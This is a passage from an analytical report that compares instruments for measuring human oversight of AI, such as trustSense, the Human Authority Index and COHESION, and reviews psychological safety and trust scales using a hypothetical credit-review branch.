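Fotis and colleagues gave an example in which responsibility and ethics made up 25% of the score and the other four dimensions made up 15% to 20% each. The later version weights every dimension equally, which Kioskli and colleagues justify as transparent and free of subjective bias. But equal weighting is also a judgement. It makes interpreting outputs critically count for one thirteenth of the total, the same as access to technological resources. If branch A's reviewers scored 1 on proficiency and 4 on everything else, their average would be about 3.8, which is in the "high" band that Fotis and colleagues published.

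In teams of two to eight, the manager gathers views in a meeting and submits one consensus answer. Kioskli and colleagues say this protects team members because no answer can be traced to an individual. But the manager still hears what each person says in the meeting. A reviewer at branch A who thought that managers punished people for overriding the AI would have to say so in front of the manager who submits the team's score.

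Members of larger teams answer separately through a shared anonymous link. Each person's browser calculates one overall score and sends it to the server, which adds it to a running total, adds one to the count of respondents, and discards the score. The team's result is the total divided by the count. This protects privacy well but hides disagreement within a team. If four people score 5, 5, 2 and 2, the server stores a total of 14 and a count of 4, as it would if all four had scored 3.5. A manager could not tell from the result whether everyone is fairly content or half the team sees serious problems.

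Storing a third number, the running total of the squared scores, would reveal the spread. That total would be 58 for the divided team and 49 for the united one, which gives standard deviations of 1.5 and 0. But in a team of two, anyone with all three numbers could work out both scores, so designers have to choose between anonymity and detail. Because the server also keeps no identifiers or timestamps, nobody can tell whether one person answered twice, or whether the same people answered before and after a training course.

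### How trustilio tested trustSense

Fotis and colleagues used workshops to develop the questionnaire's items. They began with the research literature and a panel of four experts, then asked 35 partners in the FAITH project to review the draft for relevance, clarity, gaps and repetition. The partners included AI developers, social scientists and professionals from healthcare, ports and media, but apparently nobody from lending. Their comments led to a large change, in which Fotis and colleagues rewrote statements about individuals as statements about the team. Such a review gives evidence of content validity, meaning that informed people think the items cover the right topics, but it cannot show that teams with high scores oversee AI better. Fotis and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested the questionnaire's reliability or construct validity.

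In the next stage, Kioskli and colleagues tested the working trustilio platform with software scripts that filled in the questionnaires for invented personas at different levels of maturity. Personas with more experience got higher scores and more advanced advice. The attacker questionnaire gave similar results, and all ten invented attackers of moderate ability were rated "moderate". The researchers conclude that the tool detects differences in maturity.

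The scripts could not have tested whether the instrument measures the intended construct, because the researchers decided what the personas would answer. If a script enters low numbers for a team labelled immature, the average will be low and the label will appear to fit, whatever the items are about. The test does check that the software adds up correctly and attaches the right advice to each band, which is worth knowing before a launch. Testing the construct requires real teams and independent knowledge of how they differ. For example, researchers could compare the trustilio scores of reviewers who catch most planted errors with those of reviewers who catch few. Kioskli and colleagues chose scripts partly to avoid collecting personal data.

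Kioskli and colleagues also report a pilot with real people, at a mid-sized European healthcare provider that used an AI diagnostic tool. The AI technical team scored 3.9 out of 5, with lower values for resilience and openness to interventions. The cybersecurity team scored 3.5, with lower values for motivation and commitment, which the researchers attribute to fatigue from workload. Management then prioritised resilience workshops and mentoring between teams. After three months, the teams' self-assessments had risen by 0.3 to 0.4 points in the weak dimensions.

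The clinicians are the nearest equivalent to branch A's reviewers because they would accept or reject the tool's diagnoses. They did not take part in the pilot, so it provides no evidence on whether the questionnaire works for overseers of this kind.

The gains are also weak evidence that the training worked. The teams rated themselves both times, and by the second time they had taken part in a programme aimed at their low scores. The pilot had no comparison group, and low scores tend to rise on a second measurement because some of them were low by chance. The paper does not give the number of respondents, and in a team of five, a single member moving from 2 to 4 would raise the average by 0.4. It also does not explain how the pilot obtained results for separate dimensions if each browser sends only one number.

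Kioskli and colleagues call trustSense "empirically validated" in their abstract but are more cautious in their limitations section. There they note its reliance on self-report, incomplete psychometric validation across sectors, and a period too short to link scores to outcomes such as fewer incidents. They plan larger trials and checks against incident logs.

These limitations matter more because trustilio's researchers also use the score in AI-TAF, their framework for rating the risk of AI systems. A team of medium maturity or above lowers the system's risk rating by one level, and a team below medium raises it by one. AI-TAF makes a further adjustment based on how the team compares with its likely attacker. In the bands that Fotis and colleagues published, medium begins at 2.5. If the credit system's risk started at "high", a team score of 2.49 would make it "very high" and a score of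 2.5 would make it "medium". A team that rated itself slightly too highly could therefore end up with weaker controls on the system it oversees.

### The Human Authority Index

The Human Authority Index (Chirgwin, 2026, *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*) was developed for heavy industry settings such as mining control rooms, where operators supervise fleets of driverless trucks. Chirgwin argues that an operator may understand a situation perfectly and still not know whether she is allowed to act. The index treats authority to act as a property of the whole system and describes it in three dimensions. Decision clarity is how well people understand who decides what, and when to override or escalate. Cognitive sustainability is whether the work's mental demands stay manageable over a shift and a career, including whether people keep their skills. Psychosocial safety covers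 a sense of control, a meaningful role, and feeling safe to raise concerns or report errors.

An appendix turns these three dimensions into a scoring instrument and adds a fourth, which covers whether the organisation designed the work to support human authority. Each dimension is worth 25 of the 100 points, and the most points go to the questions where failure would be most dangerous.

| Dimension | What the fourteen questions cover, with maximum points |
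|---|---|
| Decision clarity | Override capability (8); decision ownership (7); escalation (6); access to explanations (4) |
| Cognitive sustainability | Current operating skills (10); mental load (8); whether the role needs real expertise (7) |
| Psychosocial safety | Agency and influence (7); safety climate (7); quality of the work (6); fairness of surveillance and monitoring (5) |
| Work design | Allocation of tasks and authority (10); competence and training (9); interface and information (6) |

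This instrument comes closer to assessing psychological safety and ownership than trustSense does. Its safety climate question covers whether operators feel safe to raise concerns, depart from procedures and report errors without fear of blame. Two questions cover ownership: whether a named person owns the outcome of the decision and knows it, and whether operators feel that their own decisions have real consequences. The answers could differ at branch A, since a reviewer may know that her name is on a file and still think that her review changes nothing. No question directly covers critical engagement. A reviewer needs skills, expertise and a manageable workload to examine an output properly, but could have all three and still click "confirm" without doing so.

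Chirgwin proposes combining documents, workload measurements and operators' own reports. The appendix does not provide survey items for operators or a rule for awarding partial points, so if branch A had a working override procedure that nobody had tested, one assessor might give it six points out of eight and another three. Organisations may also adjust the weights to their circumstances, which would prevent direct comparison of their totals.

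The paper states that the index aligns with the AI Act, but it does not match questions to clauses. The index fits the Act only partly. The override question corresponds to clause (d) of Article 14. The question on explanations is about the accountable executive, while clause (c) is about the overseers. At branch A, the accountable executive would be one of the six senior people. No question mentions automation bias or a way to stop the system. The appendix links the index more closely to a 2026 workplace safety law in New South Wales.

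Chirgwin says that the index is a conceptual model without empirical validation, and that its use outside heavy industry, including in finance, needs separate research. The 34% rise in near-miss reports after a redesign, which appears in the paper, comes from an invented scenario. Chirgwin works for the Chameleon Mettle Group in Perth and describes the instrument as already deployed, but the paper gives no results from that use and no terms for obtaining the instrument.

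### Instruments that score structure and records

Some practitioners would rather measure what an organisation has built, or what its systems record, than ask people how they feel. The Human Layer is a series of papers by Ahmad Noureddine, founder of the company AtivoLabs. The papers are on Zenodo, an open repository that does not peer-review deposits. The second paper describes an architecture for human oversight with five components. Noureddine argues that these depend on one another, so removing one breaks the guarantees the others provide.

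The third paper turns the architecture into a scoring framework with five levels of maturity, three tiers of risk and a self-assessment instrument. Noureddine bases the score on minimum levels to stop organisations from averaging away a weakness. The framework also covers how to calibrate oversight when the right answer arrives late, as it does with loans, and uses "verification sampling" with safety limits on the probes. In the abstract, Noureddine presents the framework as an auditable standard but reports no trial in an organisation and no evidence that higher levels go with better oversight.

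COHESION is a commercial specification that scores oversight from telemetry (data that systems record automatically as people work). It has seven dimensions with fixed weights: escalation integrity (18%), review cadence (16%), decision authority (15%), reviewer competence (14%), independence (13%), auditability (13%) and override capability (11%). The vendor's software returns a score for each dimension and a composite from 0 to 1,000, with a signed file of evidence. An organisation passes only if it reaches an "Article 14 threshold" on every dimension. The vendor set these thresholds itself, because Article 14 contains no numbers.

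The vendor's claims need checking. On its page, it says that regulators cite the specification, but it names none and presents no validation study. Its chart of "judgment decay" shows reviewers' exercise of judgement under automation falling below a 60% "Article 14 floor" in the ninth month and reaching 22% in the eighteenth. The pattern is plausible, but the vendor labels the curve as illustrative, so it is not a finding.

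Unlike self-report, telemetry is not inflated by a reviewer's high opinion of herself. But a log may show that she confirmed a recommendation after nine seconds without showing whether she was careless, rushed or afraid to disagree. Telemetry also raises the opposite privacy problem to trustSense's. COHESION's vendor acknowledges that the telemetry is personal data under the GDPR. Reviewers who know that software is timing their judgements may feel less free to take their time over a doubtful file, so Chirgwin was right to include a question about monitoring in her index.

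*Judgment Assurance Framework (JA)* assesses oversight through records of individual decisions. Each time a person applies judgement to an AI-mediated outcome, the organisation makes a record at that moment, which a feedback function then evaluates. The framework includes a minimum control standard, which sets conditions for conforming, and a guide to assessment and evidence. It appeared on Futurium, a discussion platform that the European Commission hosts, but this does not make it an official standard. For branch A, such records would show what a reviewer wrote about each file, though people can learn to write a good reason for a decision they barely considered.

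### HOFAI

The most relevant project may be HOFAI, a doctoral project at the Austrian company Virtual Vehicle Research that was planned to run from February 2023 to January 2026. According to FFG, it aimed to develop a modular instrument that would measure oversight as a whole and in its parts, such as situation awareness and users' mental models of the AI system. Developers would then be able to see which part was missing and redesign the system.

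HOFAI also set out to study how the degree of oversight affects the results that people and AI achieve together, and to write design guidelines from the findings. The other instruments lack evidence of this kind. But FFG's August 2025 entry lists the project as still running and names no publications or finished tool. The planned end date has passed, so an interested lender could ask Virtual Vehicle Research what came of it. The project was aimed mainly at developers, so any resulting instrument might need adapting before a deployer could use it.

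### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Maker and terms | Who answers | Result | Link to the AI Act | Published evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | European Commission; free | The organisation, often the developer | Guidance on seven requirements | Predates it | None specific to overseers' performance |
| Spanish self-assessment | AESIA; free | Provider or deployer | Indicators of progress and a plan | Guide follows Article 14 by paragraph | None offered in the guide |
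| trustSense | trustilio, a company; open web link in 2025, no price in the papers | Teams, or the manager for a small team | Average from 1 to 5 | General; no mapping of items | Item workshops, scripted tests, one pilot without the AI's users |
| Human Authority Index | Chirgwin, Chameleon Mettle Group; no terms in the paper | Assessors, using documents, measurements and operators' reports | 0 to 100 | General claim of alignment | None yet, as Chirgwin states |
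| Human Layer | Noureddine, founder of AtivoLabs; on an open repository | The organisation | Five maturity levels, set by minimums | Names compliance with the Act among its topics | None reported in the abstract |
| COHESION | Commercial vendor; specification public, scoring through its software | Nobody; it uses telemetry | 0 to 1,000, with thresholds | Vendor's own Article 14 thresholds | None on the vendor's page |
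| HOFAI | Virtual Vehicle Research, with Austrian public funding | To be decided by the project | Planned scores for oversight and its parts | Designed with the Act in mind | None listed by FFG |

None of these instruments uses psychological safety, critical engagement and ownership as its three dimensions. The Human Authority Index comes closest, with questions on safety and ownership. An organisation that wants to measure all three can use separate research scales, though independent researchers have tested some of these much more than others. If a vendor offers a single product that claims to cover all three, the lender needs to read the items, because the names of the dimensions don't show what the product measures.

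### Questions for a vendor

Branch A's lender could put the following questions to anyone who offers it an instrument, including a consultant with a free one.

- May we see every item and the full scoring rule before we buy? If the vendor refuses, the lender cannot tell whether a "critical engagement" score comes from questions about checking files or from questions about enjoying puzzles.
- Who will answer? An instrument that only managers or developers complete gives their view of the overseers. If the reviewers answer, the lender should also ask whether their manager can see or hear what they say.
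- Which item provides evidence for which clause of Articles 14 and 26, and who decided? "Aligned with the AI Act" is not an answer. A numerical threshold with the name of an article attached is the vendor's own choice, and the vendor should be able to defend it.
- Who took part in the validation study, and how many of them were there? The lender needs results from people who review AI outputs in their daily work. Simulated respondents do not count, and software engineers are a poor substitute for credit reviewers.
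- What does the score predict? EDPS takes effective oversight to mean involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A vendor should therefore have compared scores with something outside the questionnaire, ideally how many wrong outputs people caught and how many correct ones they left alone.
- What would happen to our score if overrides stopped working? The lender can describe branch A twice, once as it is and once with an overnight process that cancels every override, and ask the vendor to score both. If the two results are nearly the same, the instrument is missing something that matters more than most of what it measures.
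- How large must a change be before it means anything? With four reviewers, one person's bad week can move an average by half a point. A vendor who sells repeat assessments should know how much scores vary when nothing has changed.
- Will the report show disagreement? If not, one frightened reviewer among three confident ones will disappear into the average. If it does, the lender should ask how the vendor prevents managers from working out who she is.
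- What do you store about each person, for how long, and who can use it? Data collected to assess oversight could easily find its way into a reviewer's performance appraisal, and reviewers who expect this will answer accordingly.
- Who carried out the validation, and what did they find wrong? Research by a maker's own staff can be sound, but an independent study is more convincing. A vendor who has tested an instrument properly will usually be able to name an item that failed and what replaced it.

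## Measuring whether staff feel safe to question the AI

Of the instruments compared above, only the Human Authority Index has a question about whether people feel safe to raise concerns, and nobody has validated that index. Research on speaking up at work is much older than any of these instruments, and most of it uses one short scale.

Suppose one of branch A's four reviewers opens a file that the credit system recommends declining, and finds payslips that show a good salary. She can overrule the recommendation with one click, but she has to contradict a system that her managers bought and write down her reasons while other files wait. She may also be wrong, and if the payslips turn out to be forged, everyone at the branch will know that she overruled a system that was right.

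Confirming the decline is much safer for the reviewer. Wrong declines rarely come to light, and if this one does, the system recommended it. If she approves the loan and the borrower defaults, the file will show that she made the decision.

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, describes a similar calculation in teams generally. People often keep quiet, even when speaking up would help the team, because admitting an error or asking for help may make them look incompetent to those who decide on promotions and pay. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion article for HR managers, cites research by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, which found that people who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent, but less so if the listener seemed open. The article adds that employees judge the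 risk by what happens to the first few people who speak up.

In an interview with Stanford GSB (2024), Edmondson described psychological safety as the belief that others expect and even welcome candour. She said that people often mistake it for comfort.

### The seven-item scale

The scale in Edmondson's paper has seven statements about the respondent's team. They cover whether the team holds mistakes against people, whether members can raise difficult problems, whether people reject others for being different, whether it is safe to take a risk, whether it is hard to ask for help, whether anyone would deliberately undermine a colleague, and whether the team values and uses each member's skills. Respondents rate each statement on seven points, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Three of the statements are negative, so the assessor reverses those scores (a 2 becomes a 6) before averaging.

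Edmondson tested the scale at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She gave a questionnaire to all 496 members of 53 teams, and 427 people in 51 teams returned it, most of them in sealed envelopes. She also asked two or three managers outside each team, who received its work, for their views of the team.

People answered the seven items consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82. Members of the same team also tended to agree. The intraclass correlation, which is high when answers are similar within teams but differ between them, was 0.39. It was only 0.04 for job involvement, which is a quality of a person rather than a team.

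Safer teams did more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. The correlation was 0.80 when members rated their own team's learning behaviour and 0.60 when outside managers rated it. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because people who like their team may rate everything about it generously. Safety also correlated at 0.47 with outside managers' ratings of team performance. Learning behaviour seemed to explain this link, since safety made no significant further difference once she took learning into account.

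The study looked at one company at one point in time, so it could not show that safety causes learning. A team that handles its errors well may come to feel safe as a result. Edmondson also acknowledges that the data could not conclusively separate psychological safety from trust. She expects learning behaviour to matter less for performance when a task is tightly constrained and has clear criteria for success. Most of Branch A's work fits that description, but the files where oversight matters do not.

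Safety can differ a lot between similar teams. The manufacturer had three publications teams with much the same set-up. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a summary of the study, reports that one scored 3.9 and the others 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the low-scoring team said that the leader did not want to know when things went badly. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes Edmondson's view that safety is a characteristic of a small work group, typically four to 20 people, and not of an organisation's culture. An assessor could therefore learn little about branch A from a good score for the lender as a whole.

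### What later studies found

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 136 samples, covering over 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Most of the studies used Edmondson's scale or a version of it. The correlations below are corrected for unreliable measurement, which makes them higher than the raw ones.

| What psychological safety correlated with | Individuals | Groups |
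|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice (suggesting improvements to how work is done) | 0.31 | too few studies |

Voice is the closest of these to what a reviewer does when she tells a manager that the credit system mishandles missing bank statements, but its link for individuals is the weakest in the table. The figure for individual performance also needs care, because it was 0.40 when someone judged the performance and 0.07 when it was measured objectively. Frazier and colleagues found no such difference for groups. Published studies also reported a stronger link with individual performance (0.54) than unpublished ones (0.19), so the published literature may exaggerate it.

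There is therefore fairly good evidence that people who feel safe share information and learn, but much weaker evidence that they perform better on objective measures. Frazier and colleagues did not analyse error-catching, though it is the outcome that matters most at branch A.

### Rewording the items for AI oversight

The original items do not mention AI. A reviewer might find it easy to ask her colleagues for help with a difficult customer and still be afraid to challenge the credit system. An assessor may therefore want to adapt some items, perhaps like this:

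| Original item | Possible version for branch A |
|---|---|
| "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." | "If I override a recommendation and turn out to be wrong, senior staff hold it against me." |
| "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues." | "Reviewers can tell senior staff that the credit system is getting something wrong." |
| "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help." | "It is difficult to get a second opinion when I doubt a recommendation." |

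The new versions are more relevant, but they may no longer measure the same thing. The first is now about one person's experience instead of the team's, so a reviewer who has never overridden anything can only guess at the answer. It also names senior staff, whose reactions reviewers probably worry about most, while the original is about the team in general. The third might also measure workload, because it is hard to get a second opinion from busy colleagues, however friendly they are.

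The alpha of 0.82 and the correlations with learning behaviour come from the original items, so an assessor can't assume they hold for new ones. Validating the new versions would start with asking a few reviewers to explain in their own words what each item means. A much larger group would then answer the old and new items together, to show whether the new ones form a consistent scale and measure something other than workload or trust in the AI system. Edmondson similarly tested whether her safety items and learning items measured the same thing, and found that they separated cleanly. Finally, someone would have to compare the scores with behaviour, such as how often reviewers challenge outputs they believe are wrong.

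Four reviewers are far too few for this, though a lender with many branches could pool reviewers across them. Until it has done so, the cautious choice is to use all seven original items unchanged and report any AI items separately, question by question. Changing the number of points on the answer scale or translating the items also needs new checks.

### Recent evidence from workplaces that use AI

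*Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm, 56% of whom used AI tools at work. Each extra point of psychological safety was associated with 30% higher odds of using AI. For example, if 56% of one group used AI, we would expect about 62% of an otherwise similar group that scored one point higher to use it. Among those who already used AI, psychological safety did not significantly predict how often they used it or how long they had been using it.

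All three outcomes are about use, and Reich and colleagues did not measure whether people checked what the AI produced, so the study is not evidence that feeling safe improves oversight. Branch A's reviewers have to use the credit system anyway. The finding might even give a lender some cause for concern, since staff who feel safe enough to try an AI tool have not necessarily learned to doubt it.

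The study also shows the problems of adapting a scale. It used eleven items built on Edmondson's framework. One item, about looking for counterarguments, is closer to critical engagement than to safety. Reich and colleagues report alphas for the three parts of the scale (0.79 to 0.87) but no test of whether those parts are distinct. The paper describes a seven-point scale in one place and a five-point scale in another. Its average of 3.91 would be well above the midpoint on five points but slightly below it on seven.

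A survey by Writer, a company that sells an AI platform to businesses, comes closer to measuring fear of questioning AI. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, Writer surveyed 2,400 executives and employees in the UK. It found that 28% of employees had seen AI tools at work produce outputs that were dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten feared retaliation if they reported harmful or unethical AI behaviour to their employer. Yet 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

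The survey is from Writer, a vendor with a commercial interest in how companies manage AI. The article does not give the wording of the questions or say how many respondents were executives. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between executives and employees is large enough to be worth looking for elsewhere.

beSpacific's *Creating psychological safety in the AI era* reproduces a summary of an MIT Technology Review Insights survey of 500 business leaders. In the survey, 73% felt safe to give honest feedback at work, but 22% had hesitated to lead an AI project because they might be blamed if it went wrong. These answers don't measure how safe the leaders' staff felt.

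Senior and junior staff sometimes feel similarly safe. In the consulting firm, directors averaged 4.00 for psychological safety and analysts 3.91, and Reich and colleagues found no significant difference between job levels. They asked everyone about their own experience, whereas Writer asked executives what they believed about other people. An assessor at branch A could do both by giving the scale to all ten staff and asking the six senior people to predict the reviewers' answers. If the prediction is much too high, managers are unlikely to fix the problem because they don't know about it.

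### Why branch A's average is misleading

Suppose all ten people at branch A answer the seven items on a five-point scale. The six senior people each score 4.6 and the four reviewers each score 2.6. The mean is (6 × 4.6 + 4 × 2.6) / 10 = 3.8, which looks respectable even though nobody at the branch scored close to it.

An agreement index called r_wg can detect this. It compares the variance of the team's scores, s², with the variance that would result if people chose their answers at random. If all five answers are equally likely, the random variance is (5² − 1) / 12 = 2, so:

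r_wg = 1 − s² / 2

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random answers would give. At branch A, six scores are 0.8 above the mean and four are 1.2 below it. The squared differences add up to 6 × 0.64 + 4 × 1.44 = 9.6. Dividing by 9, one less than the number of people, gives s² = 1.07. The index is therefore 1 − 1.07 / 2 = 0.47. By custom, researchers want at least 0.70 before they treat an average as a property of the team.

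This rule follows from the definition of psychological safety as a shared belief. Edmondson holds that it describes a team only if the members perceive it similarly. Branch A's staff do not, so the score of 3.8 does not measure psychological safety at branch level. The assessor should report that the branch is divided, with senior staff at 4.6 and reviewers at 2.6. The reviewers' figure matters most for oversight because they handle the recommendations. The senior staff may be reporting their own experience accurately, since they are the people whose reactions the reviewers fear.

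Passing the 0.70 threshold is much weaker evidence than failing it. Scores in the consulting firm had a standard deviation of 0.61 on a five-point scale, which gives an r_wg of 1 − 0.37 / 2 = 0.81 for more than 2,200 employees around the world, most of whom have presumably never met. People seldom use the whole scale, so almost any group's answers will agree more than random answers would.

Another version of the index, for scales with several items, gives higher values. If each of the seven items had a variance of 1.07, branch A would score 0.86 on that version, well above the threshold, even though its staff would be just as divided. An assessor should therefore decide in advance which version to use, and look at the individual scores whatever the result. The intraclass correlation that Edmondson used cannot replace the index at a single branch, because it requires several teams to compare.

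Part of the disagreement may come from the words "this team". A senior manager may have the six senior people in mind, while a reviewer thinks of the whole branch. The questionnaire should say who belongs to the team.

### When fear hides itself

A reviewer who is afraid to contradict the credit system may be just as afraid to say so in a survey, where her safest answer is that everything is fine. The scale is therefore likely to be least accurate where staff are most afraid, and a low score is usually more credible than a high one. Having a manager collect the answers, as trustSense does in small teams, makes this inaccuracy worse.

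Edmondson used sealed envelopes and coded the questionnaires by team, so she could not identify individuals. These measures give less protection at branch A, where a manager could guess which of the four reviewers wrote what. Someone from outside the branch should collect and keep the answers. Missing answers are also informative. Two of the furniture company's teams returned no questionnaires and said they were too busy, which may have been true. If one of branch A's four reviewers does not respond, the assessor should report that a quarter of the answers are missing.

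It helps to ask about events as well as feelings. UNLEASH suggests asking whether managers have shared a near miss and the improvement that followed. An assessor could ask reviewers when somebody last told a senior colleague that the system was wrong, and what happened next. Reviewers can still refuse to answer, but a question about a specific occasion makes it harder to give vague reassurance.

Counting reported errors is a risky alternative to asking staff about fear, though some managers prefer it. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 study in which Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led units to have fewer errors, but detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She reasoned that the rate depended both on how many errors people made and on how willing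 they were to report them, and that willingness might matter more where errors had serious consequences.

The nurses' accounts support this interpretation. In one unit, as Edmondson later recounted, a nurse said that mistakes with toxic drugs were so serious that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse in another unit of the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, a second researcher observed the units without knowing Edmondson's findings or hypotheses, so he was not just looking for what she hoped to find. Eight units is a small sample, but a count of reports leaves out the errors that people kept to themselves, whatever the sample size.

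Imagine that the credit system makes 20 wrong recommendations at each of two branches, and reviewers notice ten at each. Reviewers at branch A report two of them, while those at branch B report eight. The lender's monthly chart therefore shows four times as many errors at branch B, and its manager may have to explain why. If he responds by discouraging reports, the chart will show fewer errors even though the branch has become worse at overseeing the system.

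UNLEASH makes the related point that a sudden absence of reports deserves scrutiny while AI use is growing, and that an early rise may just mean that managers can see more. So if branch A tries to make reviewers feel safer, it should expect reports to go up at first. But an assessor cannot tell from the number of reports alone whether a branch is more honest or its AI system is worse. The assessor also needs to know how many errors there were to find, which is one reason to plant errors deliberately.

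### Whether safer teams oversee AI better

A team can feel safe to question the AI and still trust it too much. If nobody at branch A suspects that the credit system is wrong, feeling safe won't lead anyone to question it. Edmondson warns against confusing safety with cohesiveness, because members of close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree. Four reviewers who get on well and all admire the system might score highly on her scale without ever questioning a recommendation.

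A reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation only if she notices it and then acts, so feeling safe helps only with the errors she notices. Suppose that branch A's reviewers notice 20 of every 100 wrong recommendations but, because they are afraid, act on only half of those and correct ten. If they lost their fear and acted on 90% of what they noticed, they would correct 18. If they stayed afraid but noticed 60, they would correct 30. With both improvements, they would correct 54.

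Its supporters could reply that safety also helps people notice more. If a reviewer feels free to tell her colleagues about the missing bank statements, three other people then know to look for them. This fits the link between safety and learning behaviour, and it is probably the best argument that safety improves oversight over time. But somebody has to spot the problem first, and neither Edmondson nor Frazier and colleagues tested the idea on people who oversee AI.

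Feeling safe might also lead staff to override more correct recommendations. A frightened reviewer may intervene only when she is certain, so she misses many errors but rarely overturns a correct recommendation. If she no longer fears being wrong, she may act on weaker doubts. Some of those doubts will be mistaken, and the lender will then decline applicants it should have approved or lend to people who cannot repay. To find out whether branch A would be better if its staff felt safer, an assessor has to count both the errors they miss and the correct recommendations they overturn.

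## Measuring whether staff examine what the AI produces

Whether a reviewer notices a wrong recommendation depends largely on her critical engagement, meaning whether she examines an output before accepting or rejecting it. Critical engagement is hard to measure because a reviewer who accepts an output after careful thought may record the same decision as one who accepts it out of habit.

### Four steps that can fail separately

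Examining an output involves noticing that it needs a check, looking for independent evidence, comparing that evidence with the output, and deciding what to do. The table applies these steps to a case in which branch A's system wrongly recommends declining a salaried applicant because her bank statements are missing.

| Step | What a careful reviewer does | What an assessor can observe | How the step can fail |
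|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Finds it odd that someone in a steady job has such a low score | Which files she picks out as doubtful from a mixed set | She treats the file as one more routine decline |
| Seeking evidence | Opens the payslips | Which documents she opens or asks for | She reads only the system's explanation |
| Comparing | Sees that the payslips show a salary where the system assumed none | Whether she can say where the two conflict | She sees the salary but assumes the system has counted it |
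| Deciding | Overrides the decline or asks for a second opinion | Her decision and her reasons | She finds the conflict but defers to the system |

Suppose the system makes 100 such errors. Reviewers find something odd in 60 of the files, open the payslips in 45, see the conflict in 40 and override 36. The branch lets 64 errors through, and in 55 of those cases nobody opened the payslips. A course on reading payslips would address only the five cases in which a reviewer opened them and saw no conflict.

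People do not always take the steps in this order. If branch A required reviewers to open the payslips for every decline, they would not need to notice something odd about a file first. That would take several minutes per file, but it might be easier than teaching people to be suspicious of the right files.

The evidence also has to be independent of the AI system. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 physicians answered medical questions more accurately with a language model's help (82.6%) than without it (70.8%). When the model's advice came with a citation that supported it, they adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time instead of 34%) but resisted incorrect advice much less often (35% instead of 92%). The physicians had rated the cited sources, so they had not simply ignored the evidence, but the model had chosen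 it. An explanation on branch A's screen that reads "no regular income found" has a similar weakness, since it shows the reviewer what the system assumed but not what the applicant earns.

### How it differs from literacy, trust and scepticism

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills for using and judging AI. A reviewer needs some of it to know that missing documents can distort a score, but she may know this and still not open the payslips.

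*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) adopts a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A reviewer may trust the credit system but check every file because the branch's rules require it, while her colleague may distrust it but confirm everything because she has four minutes per file.

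General scepticism is the easiest of the three to mistake for critical engagement. For example, a reviewer might get 200 recommendations a week, four of them wrong, and override all 200 without opening a document. She would catch every error, but she would also overturn 196 correct recommendations.

An assessor should count both over-reliance, which is trusting an incorrect output, and aversion, which is distrusting a correct one. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared how physicians judged the outputs of two kinds of AI system. The over-reliance rates were similar, at 23.9% and 27.4%, but the aversion rates were 4.6% and 52.9%. A study that counted only over-reliance would have found the two systems nearly alike, although the exact size of the aversion rates is uncertain because they come from only five and 37 cases.

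### Trust scales

In 2000, Jian and colleagues published what is now the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automated systems. It has twelve items, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Some researchers call it the Trust in Automation Scale and others call it the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA).

Two validation studies reached different conclusions about the scale. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people observe interactions with a self-driving car or a chatbot that behaved in either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy way. The scale reached "somewhat acceptable" quality only after they removed items and scored trust and distrust separately. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) was more favourable. Two samples of 270 Americans read short descriptions of AI applications and gave clearly higher scores to systems that performed well or acted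 with integrity. The researchers called the scale valid and reliable and averaged all twelve items into one score, although their analysis of the first sample also found two factors.

The choice between one score and two matters at branch A. A good reviewer might trust the system on ordinary files and distrust it when documents are missing. If she rates all seven trust items and all five distrust items 6 out of 7, the distrust ratings are reversed to 2 and her single score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3. That is almost the same as the 4.0 scored by a colleague who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout.

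Scharowski and colleagues found that a newer questionnaire, the Trust Scale for the AI Context (TAI), performed better. Only one of its eight items is negative, so it gives little information about distrust. The 2025 study also produced a three-item short form of the older scale, which would suit an assessor who wants to question reviewers several times during a shift.

We can't tell from any of these scores whether more trust would be a good thing. In the 2025 study, models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the systems. But whether someone should follow the credit system depends on whether its recommendation is right, so an intention to follow it isn't evidence of good or bad oversight. Participants in both studies also observed or read about an AI system, and reviewing its outputs was not their job.

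### Scales of understanding and literacy

The Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale (SIPA) has users rate how far a system lets them perceive, understand and predict the way it processes information. In *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness*, Schrills, Sieger and colleagues tested it on samples of 317 and 230 people and report excellent reliability and the expected correlations with trust and perceived usefulness. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes a six-item version, with two items for each of three qualities, while *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a nine-item version.

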